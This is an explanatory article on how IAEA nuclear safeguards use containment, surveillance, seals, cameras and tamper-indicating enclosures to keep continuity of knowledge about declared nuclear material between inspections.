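# Containment, surveillance and continuity of knowledge in nuclear safeguards

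## How nuclear safeguards work between inspections

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Inspectors go to a reactor, fuel plant or store, count and measure the material there, compare the results with the state's records, and leave. Containment and surveillance (C/S) cover the time until they return. Containment means walls, containers or equipment that prevent undetected access to the material or its undetected movement. Surveillance means observation by inspectors or recording devices. The most familiar tools are seals and cameras, which inspectors use to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken basis for concluding that an item they verified earlier has not been moved, altered or replaced.

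### Who verifies whom

The legal basis for safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Under Article III, every party without nuclear weapons agrees to accept safeguards on the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). Each state then concludes its own agreement with the IAEA, based on a template titled *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) and known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. An agreement on this model is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities on the state's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere, so the state cannot submit only some of its facilities.

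Safeguards at a facility involve three parties: the IAEA, which is the inspectorate; the host state, whose obligations the inspectorate verifies; and the operator, the organisation that runs the plant. The operator measures its material and keeps the accounts, a national authority collects the figures and reports them to the IAEA, and inspectors check the reports against what they find on site.

The host state controls almost everything around an inspector. It owns or licenses the building, supplies the electricity and keeps the keys. Inspectors have to allow for the possibility that the state itself may remove the material, perhaps with help from the operator's staff and a national laboratory, whereas an ordinary security guard protects the owner's goods from outsiders. This does not imply that any particular state is cheating. If inspectors assumed the host was honest, their findings would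 only repeat its declaration, and other governments would learn nothing from them.

Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards aim to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Because the objective includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to establish what a state did with missing material or who took it.

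IAEA staff also plan on the assumption that the host state might divert nuclear material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts work out each state's plausible technical routes to enough material for a weapon, whether by taking it from declared stocks, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one, and estimate how long each would take. A route of two years or less counts as near-term. The IAEA carries out more frequent and more intensive verification for short routes and for routes through the most sensitive materials. Its verification targets for a state depend on the state's technical capabilities, the kind of agreement it has and the conclusions the IAEA has already drawn about it. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the current version of this method to 45 states.

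C/S applies to routes that start from declared material or a declared plant. It does little to detect a secret plant, where inspectors have never installed cameras. To find those, the IAEA relies on other means, such as environmental samples, satellite images and the wider access a state grants if it accepts an additional protocol to its agreement. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA drew its "broader conclusion", which extends to the absence of undeclared material, for only 75 states for 2025. It was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force.

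### Accounting for the material

Nuclear material accountancy resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. Take an imaginary plant that makes reactor fuel from uranium powder. On 1 January the operator declares an inventory of 20,000 kg of uranium, and inspectors confirm it. Over the year 6,000 kg arrive and 5,000 kg leave as finished fuel, so the books should show 21,000 kg at the end. The operator then stops the process, weighs everything and finds 20,980 kg. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

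(opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory = material unaccounted for

(20,000 + 6,000 − 5,000) − 20,980 = 20 kg

A difference of this sort is not by itself evidence of theft, because scales have errors, powder settles in pipes and filters, and some uranium leaves in waste that is hard to measure. Evaluators ask whether measurement error could plausibly account for the gap. If the combined uncertainty of all the weighings came to 0.2 per cent of the 21,000 kg, or 42 kg, a difference of 20 kg would be unremarkable, but one of 200 kg would need explaining.

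How inspectors account for nuclear material depends on its form. Fuel assemblies, storage casks and gas cylinders are items. Each has an identity, and an inspector can count them and should find that the count matches the records exactly. Powder, gas and solution are bulk material, which an operator can only weigh, sample and analyse, so the measured and recorded amounts almost never match to the gram. The same uranium can pass from one category to the other. A cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, is an item as long as its valve stays shut, but its contents become bulk material once the operator connects it to the plant.

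At plants that handle bulk material, the IAEA routinely and formally evaluates the material balance wherever the inventory or throughput exceeds one significant quantity (defined below). Evaluators combine the operator's figures with the inspectorate's own measurements, which come from laboratory analysis of samples and from instruments that measure the material's radiation through the closed container. The reasoning is simpler for items, and C/S helps most with them. If an inspector has measured the contents of a cask once and can later establish that nobody has opened or exchanged the cask, the old measurement still holds.

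### How much material, and how soon

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share. Enriched uranium is called low enriched if it contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235 and highly enriched if it contains 20 per cent or more. Spent fuel is fuel that an operator has removed from a reactor after use. It is intensely radioactive and contains plutonium that formed while the reactor ran. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium and the leftover uranium from the rest of the spent fuel.

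A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which one cannot exclude the making of a nuclear explosive. It includes an allowance for the material that a bomb-maker would lose during processing, so it is not the same as the critical mass in the finished weapon. The timeliness goal is the target time within which the inspectorate should detect the diversion of such an amount. The IAEA uses these values:

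| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Fresh (unirradiated) highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel, including spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals depend on how much work a state would still have to do to make a weapon from the material. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium are close to usable in a weapon. Spent fuel first needs reprocessing behind heavy shielding, and low enriched uranium needs a good deal more enrichment. The goals are performance targets for the inspectorate, and the IAEA refers to them when inspections stall. In a July 2025 letter, for example, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium.

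For uranium, the weights refer only to the uranium-235. At 4 per cent enrichment, 75 kg of uranium-235 corresponds to almost 1,900 kg of uranium. The 20 kg missing from the imaginary fuel plant would contain 0.8 kg of uranium-235, about one per cent of a significant quantity and too little to cause serious concern.

Measurement error is a much bigger problem with plutonium. If a reprocessing plant separates 4,000 kg a year and measures this flow to within 0.5 per cent, the uncertainty is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. Someone who diverted plutonium gradually could in principle take enough for a weapon without the loss exceeding the error in honest measurements. Calculating the material balance more often helps, because each balance then covers less material, but the operator loses production time. This is one reason why inspectors at such a plant also want to know whether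 anything has left the building by an unauthorised route.

### The time between visits

Inspectors cannot stay at every safeguarded site all year. The IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* figures for 2022 list 1,353 facilities and other locations under safeguards and 14,066 days of verification in the field, or a little over ten days per location. Some sites get fewer days and others more, because the IAEA concentrates its effort where the material is most sensitive. Even so, most safeguarded material spends most of the year with no inspector nearby.

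Suppose an inspector counts 40 casks of spent fuel in March, finds everything in order, and counts 40 again in September. Even if both counts are correct, the operator could have diverted fuel in between. It could have emptied a cask in April and put it back, swapped a cask for a dummy of the same shape and weight, or borrowed a cask from another site for the day of the inspection to cover for a missing one. If the inspector does discover a loss in September, the diversion may be five months old, well outside the three-month detection goal for irradiated fuel.

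More frequent visits would narrow the gap, but to meet a one-month goal by measurement alone, inspectors would have to return every month and measure everything again. This is expensive for the inspectorate and disruptive for the operator, and with spent fuel it also exposes people to radiation. Unannounced inspections are cheaper, and they deter diversion because a diverter can no longer choose a safe day. But the inspector still sees only what is there on the day of the visit and learns little about the week before.

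Containment and surveillance (C/S) measures cover the period between inspections. An inspector who has verified 40 casks can seal them, leave a camera recording the hall, and examine the seals and images at the next visit. If both are in order, checking a few casks may be enough. If a seal has broken or the recording has a gap, the inspector may have to identify and measure the material again. Whether that is practicable depends heavily on the material and how the operator has stored it.

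### The legal place of containment and surveillance

INFCIRC/153 describes material accountancy as the safeguards measure "of fundamental importance" and containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures". After its work in each area of a facility that has a separate material balance, the inspectorate has to state how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. A seal or a camera cannot supply such a figure. An intact seal on a cask that nobody ever measured is evidence that the contents have not changed, but not of what they are. Accountancy therefore has to come first, and containment and surveillance keep its results valid for longer.

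Safeguards agreements also use containment to help define the areas for which accountants draw up material balances. Iran's agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/214, lists this use. An account of receipts and shipments makes sense only if material enters and leaves through known points. Solid walls with few doors create such points, and inspectors can then concentrate their instruments on the doors.

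"Complementary" may also understate how much the inspectorate now relies on these measures. In its 2025 report on the effectiveness of safeguards, the IAEA listed maintaining continuity of knowledge through containment and sealing among the most important elements of its verification work. In Ukraine, where the war restricted inspectors' access, it credited C/S and unattended instruments with a vital role in keeping track of material that its staff could not easily reach. The legal ranking of C/S has not changed since 1972, and C/S still depends on an earlier measurement, but it may provide most of the evidence inspectors have at a site they can seldom enter.

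### The present scale

Madden (2026), an IAEA safeguards evaluator writing in *Viewpoint*, put the number of states under safeguards at 192 in July 2026. The workload is spread unevenly among them. In mid-2025, when 191 states were under safeguards, 99 of those with comprehensive agreements also had a small quantities protocol, which reduces routine reporting and inspection for countries with little or no nuclear material. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

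Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. These equipment figures are the newest available and come from a video the IAEA showed at the symposium in November 2026. For 2023, the IAEA reported 1,376 cameras and 26,000 verified seals.

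Inspection work has grown modestly over the longer run. For 2014 the IAEA (2015) reported more than 2,700 inspections and checks of facility design, about 13,000 days in the field and more than 23,000 seals applied. The recent seal figures are not exactly comparable because they count seals that inspectors verified. Time in the field had risen by about a tenth, to 14,302 days, by 2023. The amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards are still rising, and Massimo Aparo, who heads the IAEA's safeguards department, expects the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

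## Continuity of knowledge: what it is and what it lets an inspector conclude

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines both containment and surveillance by their purpose, which is to maintain continuity of knowledge. Containment consists of structural features of a facility, containers or equipment that do this "by preventing undetected access to, or movement of, the items". Access or movement need only be detectable, so a lid that a crane driver can lift in ten minutes is adequate containment if nobody can lift it without leaving evidence. Surveillance is the collection of information, through an inspector's own observation or a recording device, about nuclear material, containment, the IAEA's equipment and activities on the site. An inspector who watches a crew load a cask is therefore carrying out surveillance, just as a camera would.

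The glossary has no entry for continuity of knowledge. The closest is the entry on seals, which refers to continuity of knowledge of the "identity and integrity" of the material. Identity means that the cask is the one the inspector verified, and integrity means that nobody has removed or altered its contents. Specialists usually add that the information supporting the inspector's conclusion must be authentic and uninterrupted. The glossary has no legal status, so it cannot settle a dispute between a state and the inspectorate over lost continuity.

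Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that develops safeguards equipment, explains the idea with a classroom exercise in its training slides *Containment and Surveillance* (2013). The class puts an object in a box, and the instructor takes the box away for the night. The students have to find ways to tell the next day whether anyone has removed, replaced or altered the object. The instructor represents the host state, which keeps the material throughout.

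"Unbroken" describes the evidence, not the inspector's awareness. An inspector who puts a simple metal seal on a cask and returns a year later knows nothing about the cask in the meantime, but if the seal is intact, the inspector learns about the whole year at once. An intact seal therefore doesn't meet a timeliness goal unless inspectors also examine it often enough.

Under the glossary, inspectors can also seal material that they have not yet verified, "freezing" it until they can measure it. The evidence from the seal then lets them apply the measurement back to the day they sealed the material.

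### Protection, accountancy and custody

Physical protection, for which the host state is responsible, means the guards, fences, locks and alarms that stop or delay thieves and saboteurs. If the state holds the keys to a strong vault, the vault may give excellent physical protection but no continuity of knowledge, because the inspectorate has to allow for the possibility that the state itself has removed material. A thin wire seal on a storage door would hardly delay a thief, but it can show that someone has opened the door.

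Accountancy supplies the measured figure, and continuity of knowledge only keeps it valid.

A chain of custody records who held an item at each moment and to whom they passed it. Courts rely on such records for physical evidence, and the IAEA needs something similar for the samples it sends to its laboratory in Austria. Researchers who study the verified dismantlement of nuclear warheads also use the term for the methods used to track a warhead from one stage to the next. Even a flawless custody record would not help inspectors with safeguarded fuel in a store, because the fuel stays with the operator during and between their visits. They need evidence they can trust even though the operator has had the material all along.

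### The inference and its premises

Suppose an inspector returns to a store, finds the seals intact and sees nothing odd in the images. The conclusion that last year's measurement still holds depends on five premises:

1. Inspectors verified the material at the start.
2. The containment and surveillance covered every credible route by which someone could remove or exchange it.
3. The devices worked throughout the period.
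4. The evidence from the devices is genuine.
5. Inspectors reviewed that evidence and found nothing they could not explain.

If the initial verification was poor, an intact seal only preserves a poor result. Verification is often partial, because inspectors measure a sample. The glossary gives an approximate formula for its size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of items, β is the probability of missing the diversion that the inspectorate is willing to tolerate, and D is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to falsify to obtain the amount of concern. A large cask of spent fuel usually contains far more than 8 kg of plutonium, so D is 1. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding one falsified cask among 40, inspectors must measure 36. For a 50 per cent chance they need only 20. If they measure 20 and then seal all 40, their chance of having found the falsified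 cask remains 50 per cent however long the seals stay intact. The formula assumes that measurement error is negligible, but an instrument that can recognise an empty cask may still miss the loss of a few fuel rods.

Evidence that one route stayed closed does not rule out removal by a route that nothing covers. A cask's lid seal may be intact, for example, even though someone has cut through the base and welded it up again. The glossary therefore treats the containment, the method of attaching the seal and the seal itself as one system, and requires inspectors to examine all three. For a heavy container whose underside is hard to see, it suggests a seal between the container and an immovable object. If that seal is intact, nobody has lifted the container, so inspectors need not lift it to check the underside. Sandia National Laboratories says that the container is as important as its seal,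 and that container integrity still gets too little attention. Inspectors have to judge the soundness of containers they neither designed nor own, because the facility chooses them.

Coverage has to be complete in time as well. If a crew could take a cask out in 20 minutes and the camera took a picture every 30 minutes, the cask could leave between two pictures. Coverage also depends on analysts correctly judging which routes are credible, meaning that a state could plausibly use them, because a route they wrongly dismiss will have no device on it.

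When a device stops working, the inspector has no evidence for the time it was off. Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* gives the example of a device that must run without failure while inspectors are away for three months. A camera that fails for just one week out of twelve could miss a diversion, which may take only an afternoon. State-of-health data show whether a device is running properly, so the inspectorate can send someone to repair it before the gap in evidence grows.

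False evidence is more dangerous than missing evidence because it looks like a good result. Inspectors will notice a dead camera at their next visit, but a camera fed a recording of a quiet hall gives them no reason to look further. The IAEA says it cannot authenticate information from equipment with a compromised security-critical component, or use that information as an independent basis for safeguards conclusions. If inspectors discovered such tampering, they would have to discard everything from the device since the last date on which they could vouch for it.

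An inspector can draw no conclusion from recordings that nobody has reviewed. Reviewing is laborious, and equipment designers have tried to reduce the work. Richter reports that a camera that records only when the scene changes can cut the number of images by a factor of up to 20. However, the conclusion then also depends on the trigger, because the reviewer never sees a movement that fails to set it off. To find unexplained events, the reviewer has to compare the images with the operator's declarations. This is easiest in a store where little moves. In a hall where cranes move containers every day for legitimate reasons, an illicit transfer may look much like a declared one.

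The conclusion depends on all five premises being true. Someone who was 98 per cent sure of each, with independent doubts, would be only about 90 per cent sure of all five. This is one reason to be cautious about the conclusion. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) says that safeguards seek to provide credible assurance because absolute assurance is impossible.

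A conclusion can still be true when one of its premises fails. If the camera watching a cask breaks down, the fuel is very probably still inside, but the inspectorate no longer has grounds for saying so and may need to identify, count or measure the fuel again.

### Material outside the inference

The inference carries an earlier result forward, so it requires an earlier result. Inspectors have none for material that a state never declared, because they have neither verified it nor drawn a boundary around it. Intact seals on forty casks therefore do not show whether the state has another cask elsewhere.

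In states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA has three separate objectives: to detect diversion of declared material at declared locations, undeclared production or processing at those locations, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Continuity of knowledge mainly helps to detect diversion. A camera may also help to reveal undeclared production, for instance if it records unreported containers entering a plant.

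### Negative, anomalous and inconclusive results

A negative result is usually welcome. It means the devices worked, their evidence passed the checks, and the review found nothing unexplained, so inspectors can still rely on the earlier measurement.

The IAEA defines an anomaly as an unusual observable condition that might result from diversion of material or misuse of safeguarded items, or an issue that frustrates or restricts the agency's ability to draw a conclusion about a state. One of its examples is evidence of tampering with a seal or camera. An inconclusive result, by contrast, consists of missing or unusable evidence. A cut seal wire is a sign that something happened to the seal, but a two-day gap in images caused by a failed disk is not a sign of anything in particular.

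The official vocabulary does not fully separate these two cases. Its list of possible anomalies includes the inability to attain a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason". A broken camera may begin as an implementation issue, a matter that needs clarification or follow-up, and become a possible anomaly if the missing evidence prevents a conclusion. It is still useful to separate the cases when reasoning about a particular cask, so that ordinary breakdowns don't lead to accusations and a diverter can't rely on gaps being dismissed as harmless.

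An anomaly does not prove that material was removed, because C/S devices respond to events around the material and not to its absence. A seal can show that somebody opened a lid, but not whether they took anything out. Richter therefore describes C/S as registering anomalies rather than diversions. An anomaly can have many innocent causes. For example, staff may break a seal by accident or to reach the equipment behind it in an emergency. The state must then normally notify the IAEA by the fastest means available, and under a comprehensive agreement it must send a special report if containment has changed unexpectedly.

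The notification explains the event, but it comes from the party whose conduct the inspectorate is verifying. Another camera may support the explanation by showing that no cask left the hall, but it cannot show what is inside a cask. The glossary therefore leaves the final resolution of a C/S anomaly to verification of the material itself. If inspectors measure the fuel and find it all there, they can rule out a continuing loss, but they may still not know what happened in the interval, such as whether the operator removed something and later put it back.

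Measurement can settle the matter only if the material is still available to measure. *The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring* (2009) raises this difficulty for instruments inside enrichment plants. An instrument that identifies abnormal material there should come with some means of containing or monitoring it. Otherwise the gas could move on through the plant and mix with other gas before an inspector arrived, and inspectors could no longer test the gas that triggered the alarm, even if the alarm was genuine.

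### Complement or substitute

Legally, C/S complements accountancy. In daily practice it also replaces some measurements, and the IAEA lists reducing the need for remeasurement among the uses of C/S. Fewer measurements mean lower costs, less disruption to the operator and a lower radiation dose. According to the glossary, the best combination of measures meets the safeguards objectives at acceptable cost and with the least disturbance to routine operations.

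An inspectorate that relies on seals instead of remeasuring gives up independent evidence, so twenty years of good seal checks are not equivalent to twenty measurements. If an instrument gave a wrong reading this year, measuring again next year may expose the error, but checking the seal will not. Likewise, if someone opens a cask and replaces the seal with a copy good enough to pass inspection, later checks may also pass, and each new conclusion will rest on the same undetected failure.

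Where the material is accessible, inspectors can limit this risk by combining seals with measurements. At a store with 40 casks, they could seal them all and measure a different four each year, which would test every cask within ten years. This saves less than using seals alone, but a mistake no longer lasts indefinitely.

Replacing measurement with C/S also makes inspectors' claims less precise. At a plant that measures its material, the inspectorate can use accountancy to estimate the probability of detecting a diversion. Richter points out that it cannot do this where inspectors make only qualitative measurements or none. They must instead make a judgement about devices, routes and opponents. He does not take this as a reason to avoid C/S. At very large processing plants, the detection probability from accountancy falls as the amount and flow of material grow, and the estimate becomes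 less useful. Much other material is now stored in thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for stocktaking. The drafters of the safeguards rules had not really considered either situation.

*Applying Knowledge Retention to Preserve a Core Safeguards Technical Area* (Peter-Stein, Smartt and Corbin, 2019) argues that compliance still depends on verifying whether anyone diverted nuclear material, and that analysis extends the verification methods at a facility without replacing them. The paper responds to a more recent doubt that, because the IAEA now evaluates each state as a whole using information from many sources, it might do better to spend money on analysis instead of seals and cameras. Peter-Stein, Smartt and Corbin all work at Sandia, which has an interest in the answer, but their argument is convincing for declared material. Trade records and satellite images may reveal a great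 deal about a country's nuclear programme, but they will rarely establish whether a particular cask still contains its fuel.

Relying on C/S is mainly a choice about cost and risk as long as inspectors could measure the material again. When they cannot, their conclusion depends almost entirely on C/S, and they can no longer remeasure the material if a device fails, which is the usual remedy.

### Two devices on the same material

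Dual containment and surveillance (C/S) uses two measures to reduce dependence on a single device. The IAEA normally applies it to material that is difficult to verify, to increase confidence in the results and reduce the need for re-verification. The second measure helps less if both can fail for the same reason.

In this illustrative example, which uses invented failure rates, a store holds 40 casks. Each device on a cask has a 5 per cent chance per year of giving no usable result, and a cask needs re-verification if none of its devices gives one.

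| Arrangement | Chance per cask of no usable result | Expected re-verifications per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device per cask | 5% | 2 | 87% |
| Two independent devices per cask | 0.25% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Two devices per cask, with a 1% chance of a shared power failure | About 1.25% | About 0.5 | 10.4% |

With one device per cask, the expected number of re-verifications is 40 × 0.05 = 2 a year. With two independent devices, both have to fail, so the chance per cask is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The expected number is then 40 × 0.0025 = 0.1 a year, or one re-verification every ten years on average.

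If all the devices share a power supply that has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing and disabling them all, the chance per cask becomes 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0025), or about 0.0125, and the expected number rises to about 0.5. The shared power supply removes a good part of the benefit of the second device, even though it fails much less often than an individual device does.

The average does not show how unevenly the losses of evidence would be spread across years. The chance of having to re-verify anything in a given year rises only from 9.5 to 10.4 per cent, and in most years the outcome is the same as if the devices were independent. But in about one year in a hundred, the inspectorate loses its evidence for all 40 casks at once. At one cask a week, re-verification would take 40 weeks, far longer than the three-month timeliness goal for spent fuel.

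Two devices of different kinds therefore preserve continuity of knowledge more reliably than two of the same kind. A passive seal has no electronics, so it still works during a power cut that stops a camera. Separate power supplies also help, but devices can fail together for other reasons. The same scaffolding can block two cameras, and two electronic seals may share a design fault.

The calculation also assumes that one usable result is enough. An older IAEA definition of dual C/S required both devices to have functioned as specified. Under that rule, the chance that a cask fails the test is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, and a store with two independent devices per cask would need an average of 3.9 re-verifications a year, almost twice as many as with one device. The older rule gives stronger evidence when both devices work, but it increases the number of re-verifications, which the second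 device was partly meant to reduce.

These failure rates describe accidental outages. The host state supplies the electricity, so a state that wanted a gap in the record could choose when the power failed. How long the devices can run on their own batteries therefore matters more than a low yearly failure rate.

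## Tamper indication: making interference leave evidence

A state could deliberately create a gap in the evidence by having its technicians open a camera, or cut into a container out of the camera's view. Inspectors are not there to stop them, but they can use equipment that shows afterwards that somebody interfered. The IAEA defines tamper indication as physical or electronic evidence of any unauthorised or undeclared attempt to access or alter its equipment, or to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of equipment, containment or data. Because the definition covers attempts, a hole drilled only partway through a container wall counts as evidence of tampering.

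### Evidence, resistance and response

Computer security engineers use more specific terms than the IAEA does. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper detection. Tamper evidence is a lasting trace that somebody can find later, such as a broken seal. Tamper resistance makes access slow and expensive, as a bank safe does. Tamper detection uses sensors to pick up an attack while it is happening, and usually triggers a tamper response, such as erasing the device's cryptographic keys. The IAEA's term, tamper indication, covers evidence and detection but not resistance or response.

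The priorities are different for weapons. According to the US Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper*, anti-tamper engineering is meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical information in American weapons systems. If an enemy captures a missile, its makers may never see it again, so traces of tampering would be little use to them. Delaying the enemy or erasing the information at least protects the design. Safeguards inspectors do come back to the cask, and they want to know whether its contents are still there.

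A barrier only delays an intruder, which helps only if someone arrives before it is breached. The IAEA has no guards at the store, so the host state could work on a lock for months with the tools of a national laboratory, and no lock would hold indefinitely. A very strong barrier would also obstruct the operator during a fire or a leak, whereas an operator can break a seal in an emergency and report it. Tamper response is also of little use, because no device can erase plutonium, and a camera that wiped its images when tampered with would destroy the record inspectors came to collect.

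Resistance still helps indirectly, because the harder a wall is to cut, the more work an intruder has to do and then hide. But Smith (2011) observes in *Tamper Evidence* that even the engineers who build resistant devices tend to regard "tamper-proof" as only an aspiration. Smith's definition of tamper evidence requires the physical change to be irreversible and observable in a later audit. Many of the difficulties with enclosures come from one of these two requirements.

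### Why a device on the door is not enough

A seal on a cabinet door does not reveal a hole drilled through the side. In *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (2015), Smartt and Gastelum of Sandia therefore distinguish tamper-indicating devices, which go on an opening, from tamper-indicating enclosures, which reveal penetration through a panel or anywhere in a volume. They judged the two equally important, although researchers had paid more attention to the devices.

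An enclosure has to cover the whole surface because the intruder chooses where to go in. One that covers 95 per cent of a cabinet may catch fewer than 95 per cent of intruders, since anyone who knows about the uncovered part will go in there. Seal bodies and camera housings need the same full coverage, because inspectors rely on evidence from these devices.

### Three mechanisms

Smartt and Gastelum sort enclosures by how they reveal a penetration. Their categories overlap, and some techniques appear in more than one.

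Damage permanently changes the outer surface of a shell integrity indicator. Anodised aluminium, the housing material of some IAEA cameras, has an oxide layer, and a cut through it exposes the bare metal. Glass and ceramic bodies shatter into fragments that are hard to put back together. Other bodies contain scattered particles of hematite, an iron oxide, and drilling irreversibly disturbs their pattern. These shells need no power and cost relatively little, and inspectors can often check them by eye. However, inspectors have to find the damage, which may be tiny or well repaired.

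Event recorders register the penetration itself. A designer can line a housing with a thin conductive layer, so that a hole breaks an electrical circuit, or run optical fibre through the walls, so that a cut interrupts the light. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has worked on a conductive fabric that wraps an entire container, with small nodes that measure the fabric's electrical resistance. An event recorder can raise the alarm at once and log the penetration without an inspector present, but it generally costs more than a passive shell and is more complex, and the active versions need electricity.

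Internal environment monitors measure a condition inside the enclosure that a penetration should disturb. In a cabinet that is always dark, a light sensor will react to a hole in any panel. Pressure and vapour sensors work similarly, as do radio systems in which a transmitter fills the space with waves and a receiver detects changes in the pattern of reflections. One sensor can cover a whole volume, wherever the intruder comes in. But the method works only if penetration changes the measured condition. A pressure sensor is useless in a cabinet that isn't airtight, and a light sensor will miss an intruder who works in the dark.

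Radio monitoring can detect very small intrusions. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues drilled a grid of 250 holes in the lid of a desktop computer, and a robot pushed a needle 0.3 mm thick through each one to a depth of 20 mm. With radio signals spread over a band of 7 gigahertz, the system detected every insertion. But a band that wide can interfere with licensed radio services, and when the researchers narrowed it to 20 megahertz, the system missed 77 per cent of the insertions in one configuration. In these tests, a programmable panel inside the case, which can change how the radio waves are reflected, stayed on one fixed setting. When the researchers tried 50 random settings at the same frequency, the share of misses varied from 36 to 70 per cent depending on the setting.

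### From a device to a room

Some methods that suit a seal do not suit a building, mainly because a building has far more surface to inspect. A seal body 30 mm across and 15 mm high has a surface of about 28 square centimetres. A cabinet 2 m tall and 60 cm wide and deep has about 5.5 square metres, some 2,000 times as much, and a room measuring 10 by 10 by 4 m has 360 square metres of walls, floor and ceiling. An inspector can examine every millimetre of the seal but cannot search a whole room closely enough to find a repaired hole the width of a pencil lead.

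Smartt and Gastelum consider it feasible to read the pattern of hematite particles on a small body, but not on a wall or even a large cabinet panel. For cabinets, the IAEA uses a powder-coated finish, which makes repairs easier to spot. An inspector can also wrap an item in several layers of printed plastic film, shrink them with heat and photograph the resulting pattern for comparison at the next visit.

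The choice of method for a room depends on what the inspectorate wants to establish. Inspectors can coat the surfaces and seal the doors to show that nobody has broken through the walls, or install microwave beams or infrared sensors that react to a person to show that nobody has been inside. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023) demonstrates a radio version of the second approach. Mirrors set at random angles in the room scatter radio waves in a pattern that depends on the exact position of everything inside, so if the pattern stays the same, nothing has moved. The method would suit a sealed store better than a working hall, where the operator has to move things every day.

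### Containers the inspectorate does not own

The inspectorate can choose the material of its own cabinets, but it has much less control over a steel storage container that belongs to the operator, who may refuse coatings or modifications. If the operator refuses, inspectors can use the container's own metal as the reference for detecting tampering, provided they have an instrument sensitive enough to measure it.

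One such instrument is the eddy-current probe, a coil carrying alternating current. It induces small circulating currents in nearby metal, which alter the coil's electrical impedance. The size of the effect depends on the metal's conductivity, its magnetic permeability (how readily it becomes magnetised) and its distance from the coil. Drilling, cutting, plugging and welding change the metal, so they change the reading.

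Tolk and Stoker (1999), in *Eddy-Current Testing of Welded Stainless Steel Storage Containers*, developed an eddy-current scanner at Sandia for American containers of nuclear material. A vault proposed for the Savannah River Site was to hold 5,000 of these containers, most under IAEA safeguards, but it would have no utilities, so inspectors could not keep them under surveillance there. In one test, the engineers drilled four holes 1 or 2 mm wide in a steel plate, plugged them with the same steel and ground the surface smooth. The plugs were invisible to the eye and nearly impossible to detect by touch, but the scan revealed all four.

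The scanner can also identify a container. Welding changes the steel unevenly and leaves a magnetic pattern around each weld. An inspector can record that pattern at the start and scan again at the next visit, and any container that no longer matches becomes suspect. Tolk and Stoker's published comparison includes only two containers, each scanned twice. The repeat scans matched closely and the two containers differed clearly, which is encouraging but weak evidence of how the method would perform on 5,000 containers over several decades. Tolk and Stoker acknowledged that the sensitivity depends on how exactly the machine can repeat a scan, and that long-term stability and possible vulnerabilities needed more testing. The scanner would have to stay in the host's building, so they planned to put it in its own tamper-indicating enclosure.

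In flash thermography, a lamp briefly warms a surface and an infrared camera records how the heat spreads and fades. A filled hole usually cools differently from the material around it. Inspectors can use this technique from a distance and on surfaces that do not conduct electricity, such as concrete walls, where eddy-current probes do not work. Both techniques compare the present state with an earlier scan, so they cannot reveal changes made before the first scan. Inspectors can also scan container surfaces with lasers.

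### What designers have to trade

A device that reacts to the slightest interference will also react to accidents, such as a forklift scraping a container, paint chipping or a cabinet being knocked. When the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tested seals for a Russian store of fissile material, it advised against adhesive seals on the containers because they were unlikely to withstand handling. An electronic tag in the same tests often failed after static discharges. The inspectorate has to follow up each false alarm, and if false alarms become routine, inspectors may stop taking real ones seriously.

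The radio system makes the trade-off explicit. What its receiver measures is the sum of four parts:

measured response = reference response + harmless drift + effect of an intrusion + noise

The system calculates how far the measured response lies from the reference and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Temperature, humidity, vibration and the computer's own fans cause harmless drift in the response. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms from this drift but makes the system more likely to miss a thin needle. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set the threshold at the largest distance they had measured in the untouched computer. This rules out false alarms in the measurements they already had, but a store may face conditions that did not occur during calibration.

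Another choice is between active systems, which need electrical power, and passive materials, which do not. Active systems can cover surfaces that inspectors cannot reach, such as the back of a cabinet against a wall or the underside of a cask. But Smartt and Gastelum note that long intervals between inspections, underwater locations and facility rules may each rule them out. Passive materials only work where someone can see them. Sealing a cask to an immovable object avoids this problem for its underside.

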